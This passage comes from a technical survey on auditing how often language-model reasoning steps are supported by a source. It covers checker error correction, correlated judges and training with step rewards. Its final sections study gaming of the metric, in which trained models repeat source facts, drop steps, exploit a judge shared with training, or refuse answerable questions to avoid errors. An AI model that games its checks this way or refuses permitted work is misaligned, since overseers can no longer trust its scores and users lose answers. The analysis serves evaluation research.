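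The table shows how often thinking changed whether an answer was correct. The last column shows what share of the answers that were right without thinking became wrong with it.

| Model size | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 | 22% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 | 15% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 | 14% |
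| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 | 11% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 | 10% |

Thinking corrected more wrong answers than it introduced at every model size. The 4B and 8B models were also more accurate with thinking on all six of Wang and colleagues' factual question sets.

Some of the lost answers must also be due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, it will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time, even if thinking has no effect. Wang and colleagues also used different randomness settings for the two modes. Comparing two runs without thinking would show how many answers change by chance.

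Yu and colleagues looked for evidence of a real trade-off. They asked whether any change to a model or its use improves its reasoning while making it less factually reliable. If ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF is the change in factual reliability, their condition is:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

Here δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that would matter. The comparison must use the same questions and evaluators, and change only one thing about the model or how it runs.

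None of the 58 sources in the survey met this standard, even without the requirements for thresholds and reporting of uncertainty. One source compared 12 pairs of models. All four pairs whose developers used both demonstrations and reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while the three that used reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA. But the data, rewards and training methods also differed, so reasoning may not explain these results. Another source found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected counterparts in long answers, but the underlying models and the amount of detail in the answers also differed. According to the survey, a comparison of Qwen3 with and without thinking found an overall gain but did not measure reasoning ability separately.

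Yu and colleagues call the trade-off unresolved rather than disproved, which seems right. Their finding is compatible with the Christmas Island example, because thinking can make some answers worse while improving accuracy overall.

Neither study measured how many false claims longer traces contain. If the error rate stays constant, a trace with four times as many claims will contain about four times as many false ones. The validity ratio won't change, and the extra steps may still help the model find the right answer.

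Longer traces also give a model more chances to correct itself. Yu and colleagues propose measuring both effects by starting from the same partial trace, varying how much the model writes and checks before it stops, and counting new false claims and corrections.

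## Estimating and correcting the checker's own errors

A checker rejects some supported steps and passes some unsupported ones, so the share it passes may be higher or lower than the share the source supports. An auditor can estimate the difference by having people label some of the same steps as supported or unsupported.

### Labelling a sample by hand

The auditor draws steps at random from the audit, and people judge them against the same source without seeing the checker's verdicts. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it is best if two people label each step and a third settles disagreements. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives two rates:

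- Sensitivity is the share of supported steps that the checker passes.
- Specificity is the share of unsupported steps that the checker rejects.

Overall agreement can't replace these rates. If people judge 95% of steps to be supported, a checker that passes every step agrees with them 95% of the time but has a specificity of zero, because it catches none of the unsupported steps.

A random sample may contain few unsupported steps, so auditors often label equal numbers of passed and rejected steps. They then need to weight the results by the share of all steps in each group. Suppose a checker passes 90% of all steps. People label 50 passed steps, of which 48 are supported, and 50 rejected steps, of which 20 are supported. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 48/68, or 71%. But across the whole audit, an estimated 86.4% of steps are supported and passed (0.9 × 48/50), and only 4% are supported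 and rejected (0.1 × 20/50). The weighted sensitivity is therefore 86.4/90.4, or 96%. Weighting also lowers the specificity, from 94% to about 63%.

### Correcting the ratio

If the true share of supported steps is θ, the checker passes this share:

Observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected ratio:

Corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

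This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method designed for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

The human validation by Nguyen and colleagues provides the two rates for their program. Its recall for faithful responses, 0.8388, is the sensitivity, and its recall for unfaithful responses, 0.9601, is the specificity. Suppose the program classifies 37% of responses as faithful, which is about what it found for ChatGPT on CWQ:

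(0.37 + 0.9601 − 1) / (0.8388 + 0.9601 − 1) = 0.3301 / 0.7989 = 41%

An example with 1,000 responses shows why this works. If 413 are faithful, the program passes about 347 of them and about 23 of the 587 unfaithful ones, for a total of 370.

These error rates are for whole responses, so we can't use them to correct a ratio of steps. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes a similar mismatch. It combines a failure rate per conversational turn with a sensitivity measured on types of failure, so it presents its corrected figures only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

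The corrected ratio is also less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues approximate its variance as:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed share among n checked items, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported items that people labelled. With 1,421 responses and about 50 labels of each kind, their method, which adds a small-sample adjustment, gives a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 49%. Checking an unlimited number of responses would narrow it only to 34% to 48%, so the auditor needs more labels to narrow it further. Without the correction, the interval around 37% would be about 34% to 40%, which is narrower but does not contain the corrected estimate.

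The denominator measures how much better the checker is than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the checker does no better than guessing and no correction is possible. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the two rates cause large errors in the result. The formula also can't estimate the true failure rate when the checker finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* reports such a batch and concludes that only independent human data could put a bound on the true rate.

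### When a calibration does not carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of supported items changes, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same. But these rates can depend on the subject, the difficulty of the steps and the model that wrote them.

Correcting the GrailQA results with the rates from CWQ gives impossible values. Nguyen and colleagues' program classified between 0.9% and 3.8% of all GrailQA responses as faithful, depending on the model. At a specificity of 96.01%, it should classify about 4% of responses as faithful even if none are, so the corrected share is below zero for all six models. The program may be stricter on GrailQA, or the estimate of its specificity may be too low, since that estimate is based on about two errors in 50 responses.

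CREATE, the benchmark of paths between entities, gives an impossible result in the other direction. If its judge made errors on GPT-5's triples at the same rates as in the hand-labelled sample, 113% of those triples would have to be true.

Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can reverse the comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points.

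Labelling a sample for each model and question set is therefore safer. These labels also allow a simpler correction, which adds the average difference between the labels and the verdicts to the observed ratio. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, this difference was about 6 points, so an observed 37% becomes 43%. A refined version was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, although it still overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, at about 15 points. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

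Error rates measured on unusually hard cases, such as the GRACE test chains, can also distort the correction. Suppose a checker passes 80% of ordinary steps, and its sensitivity on those steps is 95% and its specificity 90%. The corrected share of supported steps is 82%. If the auditor instead used a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each, taken from a hard test set, the corrected share would be 100%.

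### Gaps and outdated facts in the source

The correction estimates what careful people would find using the same source, so it can't make up for facts missing from the source. These gaps matter because readers often treat the ratio as a measure of truth.

Suppose a graph contains 70% of the true facts that a set of questions requires, and every step a model writes is true. About 70% of the steps will pass the check. If facts are missing independently of one another, 49% of two-step paths and 34% of three-step paths will pass. The missing facts probably cluster around obscure people and places, in which case more of the paths will pass, up to 70%.

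To estimate the graph's coverage, an auditor can use other sources to find 50 true steps and look them up in the graph. If the graph contains 35 of them, its coverage is 70%. An observed step validity of 63% would then suggest that about 90% of the steps are true, provided no false steps pass the check.

Coverage can be very low. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that Google found 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality. These figures include many people nobody asks about. The questions in CWQ came from queries that Freebase can answer, so the graph has at least one path to each answer. Gaps are a bigger problem when a model uses a different path or answers questions that did not come from the graph.

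Outdated reference facts can make a checker reject true claims and pass false ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes web checks of obscure Wikidata facts, in which about 95% of founding years passed, but only 50% of screenwriters and 25% of headquarters. For example, Wikidata still placed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos, though it had moved to San Jose in 2019. A checker using that entry would reject the true location and pass the old one. The researchers made only about 120 checks in total, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that auditors should report validity separately for facts that change.

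Answer keys have similar problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, examined samples from 16 question sets by hand. They judged 52% of the WebQSP examples correct, 49% of the CWQ examples and 30% of the GrailQA examples. One WebQSP question asks who the president of Peru is now, and the key's answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Another asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the key's answer is "2005". Some examples failed because the question was ambiguous, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of Freebase's triples.

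A faulty answer key affects any score that requires a correct answer, including the F1 scores of Nguyen and colleagues. It may partly explain the low scores on GrailQA. But it would lower the answer scores too, so it doesn't obviously explain why the reasoning scores fell so much further.

### Testing other thresholds

A checker with a similarity threshold has different error rates at every setting. This table uses invented rates for a set of steps of which 60% are supported:

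| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 90% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 98% | 37% | 60% |

The raw result ranges from 37% to 69% even though the model's output doesn't change. In a real audit, the corrected shares would differ a little because the error rates are estimates. If they differ a lot, at least one error rate is probably wrong. The auditor should choose the threshold using one set of labels and estimate the error rates from another, because the best threshold on a small sample partly reflects luck.

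Language-model checkers usually have no numerical threshold, but changing their instructions, such as those on how to treat partly supported steps, can move the ratio just as much as changing a threshold would.

### Shared errors among judges

Some auditors use several models as judges and take a majority vote. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

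Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, the task that a document checker performs. On the MNLI dataset, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

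The reference labels were the majority choices of 100 annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Unanimous verdicts are probably more reliable on clear-cut steps.

Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding other leading models and some small ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

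Researchers disagree about whether choosing judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company make more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one company as between companies.

An auditor should therefore treat the panel as a single checker and measure its sensitivity and specificity against human labels. Using the models' consensus as the labels would count every shared mistake as a correct verdict.

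### Confidence intervals that resample questions

The same formula applies to the steps in a chain, because their errors are correlated too. Suppose an audit covers 200 questions with eight steps each, and 75% of the 1,600 steps pass. If the steps were independent, the margin of error would be 2.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 within chains, the 1,600 steps give as much information as about 516 independent ones, and the margin is 3.7 points.

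A bootstrap avoids having to estimate this correlation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one for a similar problem, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers resampled whole papers, along with the sensitivity and specificity. In an audit of reasoning steps, the procedure would be:

1. Draw as many questions as the audit contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the steps from each one.
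2. Calculate the observed ratio for this new set.
3. Resample the human-labelled steps, also by question, and recalculate the sensitivity and specificity.
4. Apply the correction.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

To compare two models, the auditor should draw the same questions for both in each round and record the difference between their results. Some questions are hard for every model, and using the same questions keeps that difficulty from adding noise to the comparison.

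### Does the final answer influence the verdict?

A checker can also have good error rates for the wrong reason. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, studied detectors that predict from several sampled responses whether a model's answer is wrong. To find out whether the detectors were using the reasoning or only the answers, they changed the responses in two ways:

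- FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning alone.
- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer.

They ran eight detectors on responses from five models to four sets of questions. The scores below are AUCs based on the original answers. An AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a wrong response than to a right one, so guessing scores 50%.

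| Detector | Questions | Model | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Tracking shuffled objects | Gemma-3-27B | 76.17 | 54.67 |
| RACE | GPQA Diamond (science) | Gemma-3-27B | 24.28 | 59.01 |
| NSN | MATH-500 | Nemotron-30B | 50.00 | 79.72 |
| TRACT | GPQA Diamond (science) | Gemma-3-27B | 73.93 | 73.93 |

RACE compares both the reasoning and the answers, and NSN measures how much the responses agree in meaning. Both scores changed greatly even though the reasoning stayed the same. Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that many detectors respond more to the answer than to the reasoning.

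This is convincing for NSN, which had nothing to detect once every answer was identical. It is less clear for RACE, which also tests whether the answer fits the reasoning. FORCE attaches correct answers to faulty reasoning, so a method that detects the mismatch should give a different score.

TRACT, the researchers' own detector, uses features such as hedging words and step length and ignores the lines that announce the answer, so its stability mostly follows from its design. It doesn't check whether any step is true. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient.

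None of these detectors compares steps with a source, so the results don't show how often step checkers have the same fault. But a checker that processes the whole chain could easily have it. It might be more likely to accept the claim that JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa if the chain ends with the correct answer. To test for this, an auditor can run the checker on the same chain with the original answer, a correct one, a wrong one and none. Verdicts on steps that don't state the answer should change no more often than when the auditor runs the checker twice on identical text.

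A checker that passes every step would also be perfectly stable, so the auditor needs a second test that changes the steps. If the auditor replaces the city "Mobile" with "Tampa" in a supported step, the checker's verdict should change.

### A checklist for published ratios

If a report doesn't answer the third and fourth questions here, its ratio is best read as the share of steps that one particular checker passed.

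1. What counts as a step, and which steps and responses did the auditor leave out?
2. What was the source, how old was it, and how many true facts did it lack?
3. Did people label a random sample from the same models and questions, using the same unit as the ratio?
4. What were the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and how many labels does each rest on?
5. How much does the ratio change with another threshold, prompt or checker?
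6. Does the confidence interval resample whole questions and include uncertainty about the checker's error rates?
7. Do the verdicts stay the same when the final answer changes, and change when a step becomes false?

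## Raising the supported share, and what the ratio then shows

Developers can also use graph lookups and step verdicts to make models write fewer unsupported steps. This usually raises the validity ratio but makes it weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a system built to pass a check can still fail in ways the check doesn't cover.

### Blocking paths that are not in the graph

With graph-constrained decoding, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, a model cannot write a path that leaves the graph. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability. The method changes these probabilities:

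1. Starting from each entity in the question, a program collects every path of up to two hops.
2. It writes the paths as text, splits them into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, where paths that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
3. While the model writes a path, the program blocks any token that doesn't continue a branch of the tree.
4. Once the path is complete, the model writes a candidate answer without any restriction.

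If w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the path so far, the probability of the next token is proportional to:

P(wᵢ | question, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) × C(w₁, …, wᵢ)

C is 1 if the tokens form the beginning of at least one path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has written "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth" and gives "Tampa" a probability of 60% and "Mobile" 30%. If the tree's only continuation is "Mobile", C reduces the probability of "Tampa" to zero and the model writes "Mobile".

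The program keeps the ten most probable paths. A second, more general model, such as ChatGPT, then uses these paths and their candidate answers to produce the final answer.

With the constraint, 100% of correct answers on CWQ came with a path in the graph, compared with 48.1% without the constraint. The share was also 100% on WebQSP, where removing the constraint significantly lowered the share and the accuracy. As with Think-on-Graph, the 100% follows from the design. The 48.1% is more informative because it measures how often the model wrote a valid path unaided when the system answered correctly.

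The constraint also removes a warning sign. When an unconstrained model writes Tampa, the failed lookup suggests that the model hadn't learned the fact. A constrained model has to write a path from the tree, so the lookup succeeds even if the model can't identify the relevant path, or if the path it needs has three hops and is therefore missing from the tree.

In the same experiments, a perfect ratio did not ensure correct answers. On WebQSP, the system found a correct answer for 93% of questions when a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B wrote the paths, but for only 28% when the original Llama-3.1-8B did, although the constraint applied to both. ChatGPT gave the final answers both times and scored 59% without any paths, so valid but irrelevant paths probably misled it. On CWQ, relying on the first model's candidate answers instead of a second model reduced precision from 61.1% to 32.8%.

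Luo and colleagues also switched to other knowledge graphs without retraining the model. The constraint guarantees valid paths in any graph, but the benefit varied. ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 7 points on trivia questions, 6 on commonsense questions and 2 on medical ones.

A valid path can also lead to the right answer without establishing it. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the unconstrained model invented a path and gave the wrong name. The constrained model answered correctly with this path:

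Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

Both triples are in the graph, but they show only that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child together. Parents may not be married, and if the child had come from an earlier marriage, the same relations would have led to a former wife. An auditor can catch this error by replacing the names with letters and having a checker test whether "Z is X's wife" follows from "Y is X's child" and "Z is Y's parent". Removing the names keeps the checker from relying on prior information about the marriage.

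Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding on Graphs*, use a similar constraint without training the model. They require a "well-formed chain", a sequence of related triples in the graph that starts from an entity in the question and leads to an answer, and argue that this principle can make reasoning faithful and sound. The requirement rules out chains of true but unrelated facts. It doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the Ferguson path meets every part of the definition.

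### Testing whether the path answers the question

FiDeLiS, the system that Sui and colleagues built, includes a test for this problem. It extends each path one hop at a time:

1. The model lists keywords for the question, and a program scores the graph's entities and relations by their similarity to those keywords.
2. The program finds the relations and entities next to the end of the path, and ranks them as possible next steps.
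3. Guided by a plan it wrote earlier, the model chooses the most promising steps, keeping up to four paths.
4. The model rewrites the question as a statement and judges whether the path so far implies it. If so, the path is finished. If not, the search continues, up to four hops.

The ranking in the second stage looks one hop ahead. For a step with relation r and entity e, the score is:

S(r, e) = S_rel(r) + S_ent(e) + α × max[S_rel(r′) + S_ent(e′)]

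S_rel and S_ent are the similarities to the keywords, the maximum is over the steps (r′, e′) available from e, and α sets how much the next step counts. A step with low similarity to the keywords can therefore rank highly if a step that follows it has high similarity.

On the question about the Iranian rial, where Think-on-Graph went one hop too far, FiDeLiS stopped at the right point and gave three correct forms of government. Its paths on WebQSP averaged a depth of 2.4, close to the reference paths' 2.3. On CWQ they averaged 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the reference paths, so FiDeLiS may sometimes stop too early. With GPT-3.5-turbo, removing the test lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on WebQSP and 5.9 on CWQ.

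These results suggest that the test is useful, but they don't measure how often its verdicts are right. The same model chooses the steps and judges the path, so if it remembers that Hirsi Ali is Ferguson's wife, it might accept the path through their child. A graph lookup would not detect this. For such a system, a more useful ratio is the share of finished paths from which the answer follows, as judged by people who see only the path.

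### Rewarding supported steps

Documents don't list permitted paths, so developers have to use other methods, such as reinforcement learning. Because rewarding only the answer can reinforce false claims, some developers also reward supported steps.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, first with a reward for correct answers only, then with an added reward from a model that judged each step. Two other models measured the share of supported steps:

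| Model size | Training | Supported steps, Qwen judge | Supported steps, Gemma judge | Answer F1, multi-hop | Answer F1, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 67.7% | 68.2% | 17.7 | 50.7 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 63.6% | 64.8% | 39.1 | 53.5 |
| 1.7B | Answer and step rewards | 74.6% | 74.1% | 40.1 | 56.0 |
| 4B | None | 77.3% | 74.3% | 49.1 | 69.5 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 77.7% | 75.6% | 53.8 | 70.2 |
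| 4B | Answer and step rewards | 78.7% | 76.2% | 55.2 | 72.3 |
| 8B | None | 78.3% | 78.4% | 53.2 | 69.7 |
| 8B | Answer reward | 76.1% | 77.5% | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| 8B | Answer and step rewards | 79.1% | 79.8% | 63.5 | 73.9 |

For the smallest model, rewarding only answers more than doubled the score on multi-hop questions but made the reasoning steps less supported. Adding the step reward reversed that decline without lowering accuracy. The evidence for the larger models is weaker. The answer reward slightly lowered the supported share for the 8B model but raised it for the 4B model, and both rewards together improved on the original models by less than two points. Pham and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so differences this small could be noise.

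If the answer was correct, Nie and colleagues gave each supported sentence a reward of 1 and each unsupported one −1, with deductions for repetition. If the answer was wrong, every sentence got −1, even if the source supported it. They also cut each chain at its first unsupported sentence and had the model rewrite the rest from there. Both versions begin identically, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows the cut.

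On the news questions, this training lowered the share of unsupported sentences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's chains from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was correct, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was incorrect. The second attempts seem to have improved the source's support for the final answers more than the sentence rewards did. Across five question sets, the share of supported answers rose from 66.2% to 79.8% with the full method, but only to 67.2% without the second attempts.

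*FaithRL*, a separate method that happens to have the same name as the one by Nie and colleagues, uses step verdicts to decide which steps get the credit or blame for the outcome. If V is 1 for a supported step and 0 for any other, the weight M of that step in training is:

M = α + (1 − α)V if the response did better than average

M = α + (1 − α)(1 − V) otherwise

The researchers got the best results with α = 0, which reinforces only the supported steps of good responses and discourages only the unsupported steps of bad ones. A supported step is therefore not penalized when the answer is wrong, as it would be under the rules of Nie and colleagues. During training, Qwen2.5-7B's share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while two methods that rewarded only the outcome did not meaningfully improve it.

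### When the reward and the metric share a judge

Training can raise the score by producing steps that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the source supports 70% of a model's steps, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The observed share is 72%. If training leaves the true share unchanged but shifts the unsupported steps towards kinds the judge tends to miss, the judge's specificity might fall to 50%, and the observed share would then rise to 78%.

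This could have affected the experiment by Pham and colleagues. Qwen3.5-27B helped label the data that trained their reward model and was later one of the two judges of the result. The other judge was a Gemma 4 model, and a Gemma 4 model had also helped with the labels. The judges' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if neither had influenced the training.

The overlap seems to be greater in *FaithRL*. Llama-3.3-70B judged the steps during training, and the rise to 82.5% appears to be based on the same model's verdicts on the training questions. Nie and colleagues instead used HHEM-2.1, a model for detecting unsupported text, to provide the rewards and Qwen3-32B to measure the result. The two models could still miss some of the same errors, but the improvement can't come only from exploiting the quirks of one judge.

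Using related models to give rewards and to measure the result doesn't always inflate the score. Nie and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B as the source of rewards, with Qwen3-32B still measuring the result. Before training, Qwen3-32B judged 90.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's final answers to be supported. After training, it judged 91.5% to be supported with rewards from HHEM-2.1, but only 83.4% with rewards from Qwen3-8B. Any bias the two Qwen3 judges shared was too small to hide the harm done by Qwen3-8B's poor rewards.

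Another test of the training is to look for effects that don't depend on step verdicts. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to trigger the mistakes in the original models' unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model's answer score on these questions was 25.4 before training, 31.5 after training on answers alone and 40.1 after training with their method. The first score is artificially low, because the researchers chose the questions that the original model most often got wrong. The gap between the two trained models is better evidence, but it was larger on the ordinary news questions (28.6 after training on answers alone and 46.4 with their method). The method improved the answers, but this comparison doesn't show that it did so by correcting those mistakes.

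Developers should keep at least one judge out of training altogether, and an auditor needs a new sample of human labels afterwards.

### Repeating the source or writing less

Even with a perfect judge, a model can raise the ratio without reasoning better, for example by repeating the source. In one example from Nie and colleagues' training runs, the model was asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed one film and Henri Colpi the other, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned dates for both men but never compared them.

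Their penalty for redundant sentences grows with each repetition. The first sentence to repeat an earlier one scores 0.8 instead of 1, the next scores 0.6, and the fifth scores 0. A separate penalty applies to repeated phrases. Removing the sentence penalty lowered the average share of supported answers only from 79.8% to 77.9%. But that share covers the answers, so it doesn't show how much repetition would have inflated the ratio for the steps.

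A model can also raise the ratio by leaving out unsupported steps, such as the plans and restatements that the judge in *FaithRL* scores as zero. If a model wrote 100 steps, 51 of them supported, and the only change after training was the removal of 38 of the other 49, the ratio would rise from 51% to 82% with no new supported steps.

Something similar happened when the researchers tested *FaithRL* on maths problems, using the reference solutions as the source:

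| Questions | Training | Supported steps | All steps | Share | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answers only | 3,867 | 5,728 | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| GSM8K | *FaithRL* | 3,584 | 4,838 | 74.1% | 86.9% |
| MATH-500 | Answers only | 1,441 | 3,191 | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| MATH-500 | *FaithRL* | 1,098 | 2,098 | 52.3% | 53.6% |

The model trained with *FaithRL* wrote fewer supported steps on both sets, but its ratio was higher because it cut unsupported steps by a larger proportion. It also answered more questions correctly, so most of the missing supported steps were probably unnecessary. We couldn't have inferred this from the ratio alone, since it would also rise if a model skipped the difficult parts of an argument.

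Length has a stronger effect on all-or-nothing scores, because each added step is another chance for the whole response to fail. Nie and colleagues rely on such a score when they conclude that rewarding answers alone makes the reasoning less faithful. During training, the DeepSeek model averaged 337 tokens per response with their method and 1,027 with the answer reward alone, so some of that decline may reflect longer chains.

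A model can also avoid unsupported steps by refusing to answer. In *FaithRL*, a correct response earns y₀, a wrong one costs x₀, and refusing an answerable question earns nothing. Here x₀ and y₀ are the original model's rates of correct and wrong responses. Attempting an answerable question therefore pays only if the probability of being right is above:

x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

On MuSiQue-Full, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong, which puts the threshold at about 78%. After training, it refused 36.7% of the answerable questions, while the model trained on answers alone refused 10.6%. The model that refused more was right on 86% of the answerable questions it attempted, compared with 74% for the other, but it answered fewer correctly overall (54.2% of all answerable questions, compared with 65.9%). A ratio that left out refusals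 would therefore probably favour the model that refused more.

An auditor can detect repetition and omissions by listing the steps a complete argument needs and counting how many the chain contains. The question about the two films needs five steps: who directed each film, when each director was born, and which date is earlier. The table applies this count to three invented chains.

| Chain | Supported steps / steps counted | Share | Necessary steps included |
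|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the full argument and adds one invented detail | 5/6 | 83% | 5 of 5 |
| Names both directors, then repeats both facts four times | 10/10 | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| States only who directed *Codine* | 1/1 | 100% | 1 of 5 |

The best argument has the lowest validity ratio, so an audit of a model trained on step verdicts should report both the validity ratio and the count of necessary steps. A sound argument that takes another route can score poorly on this count, as it can on overlap with a reference path. The auditor should therefore accept any set of steps that establishes the answer.
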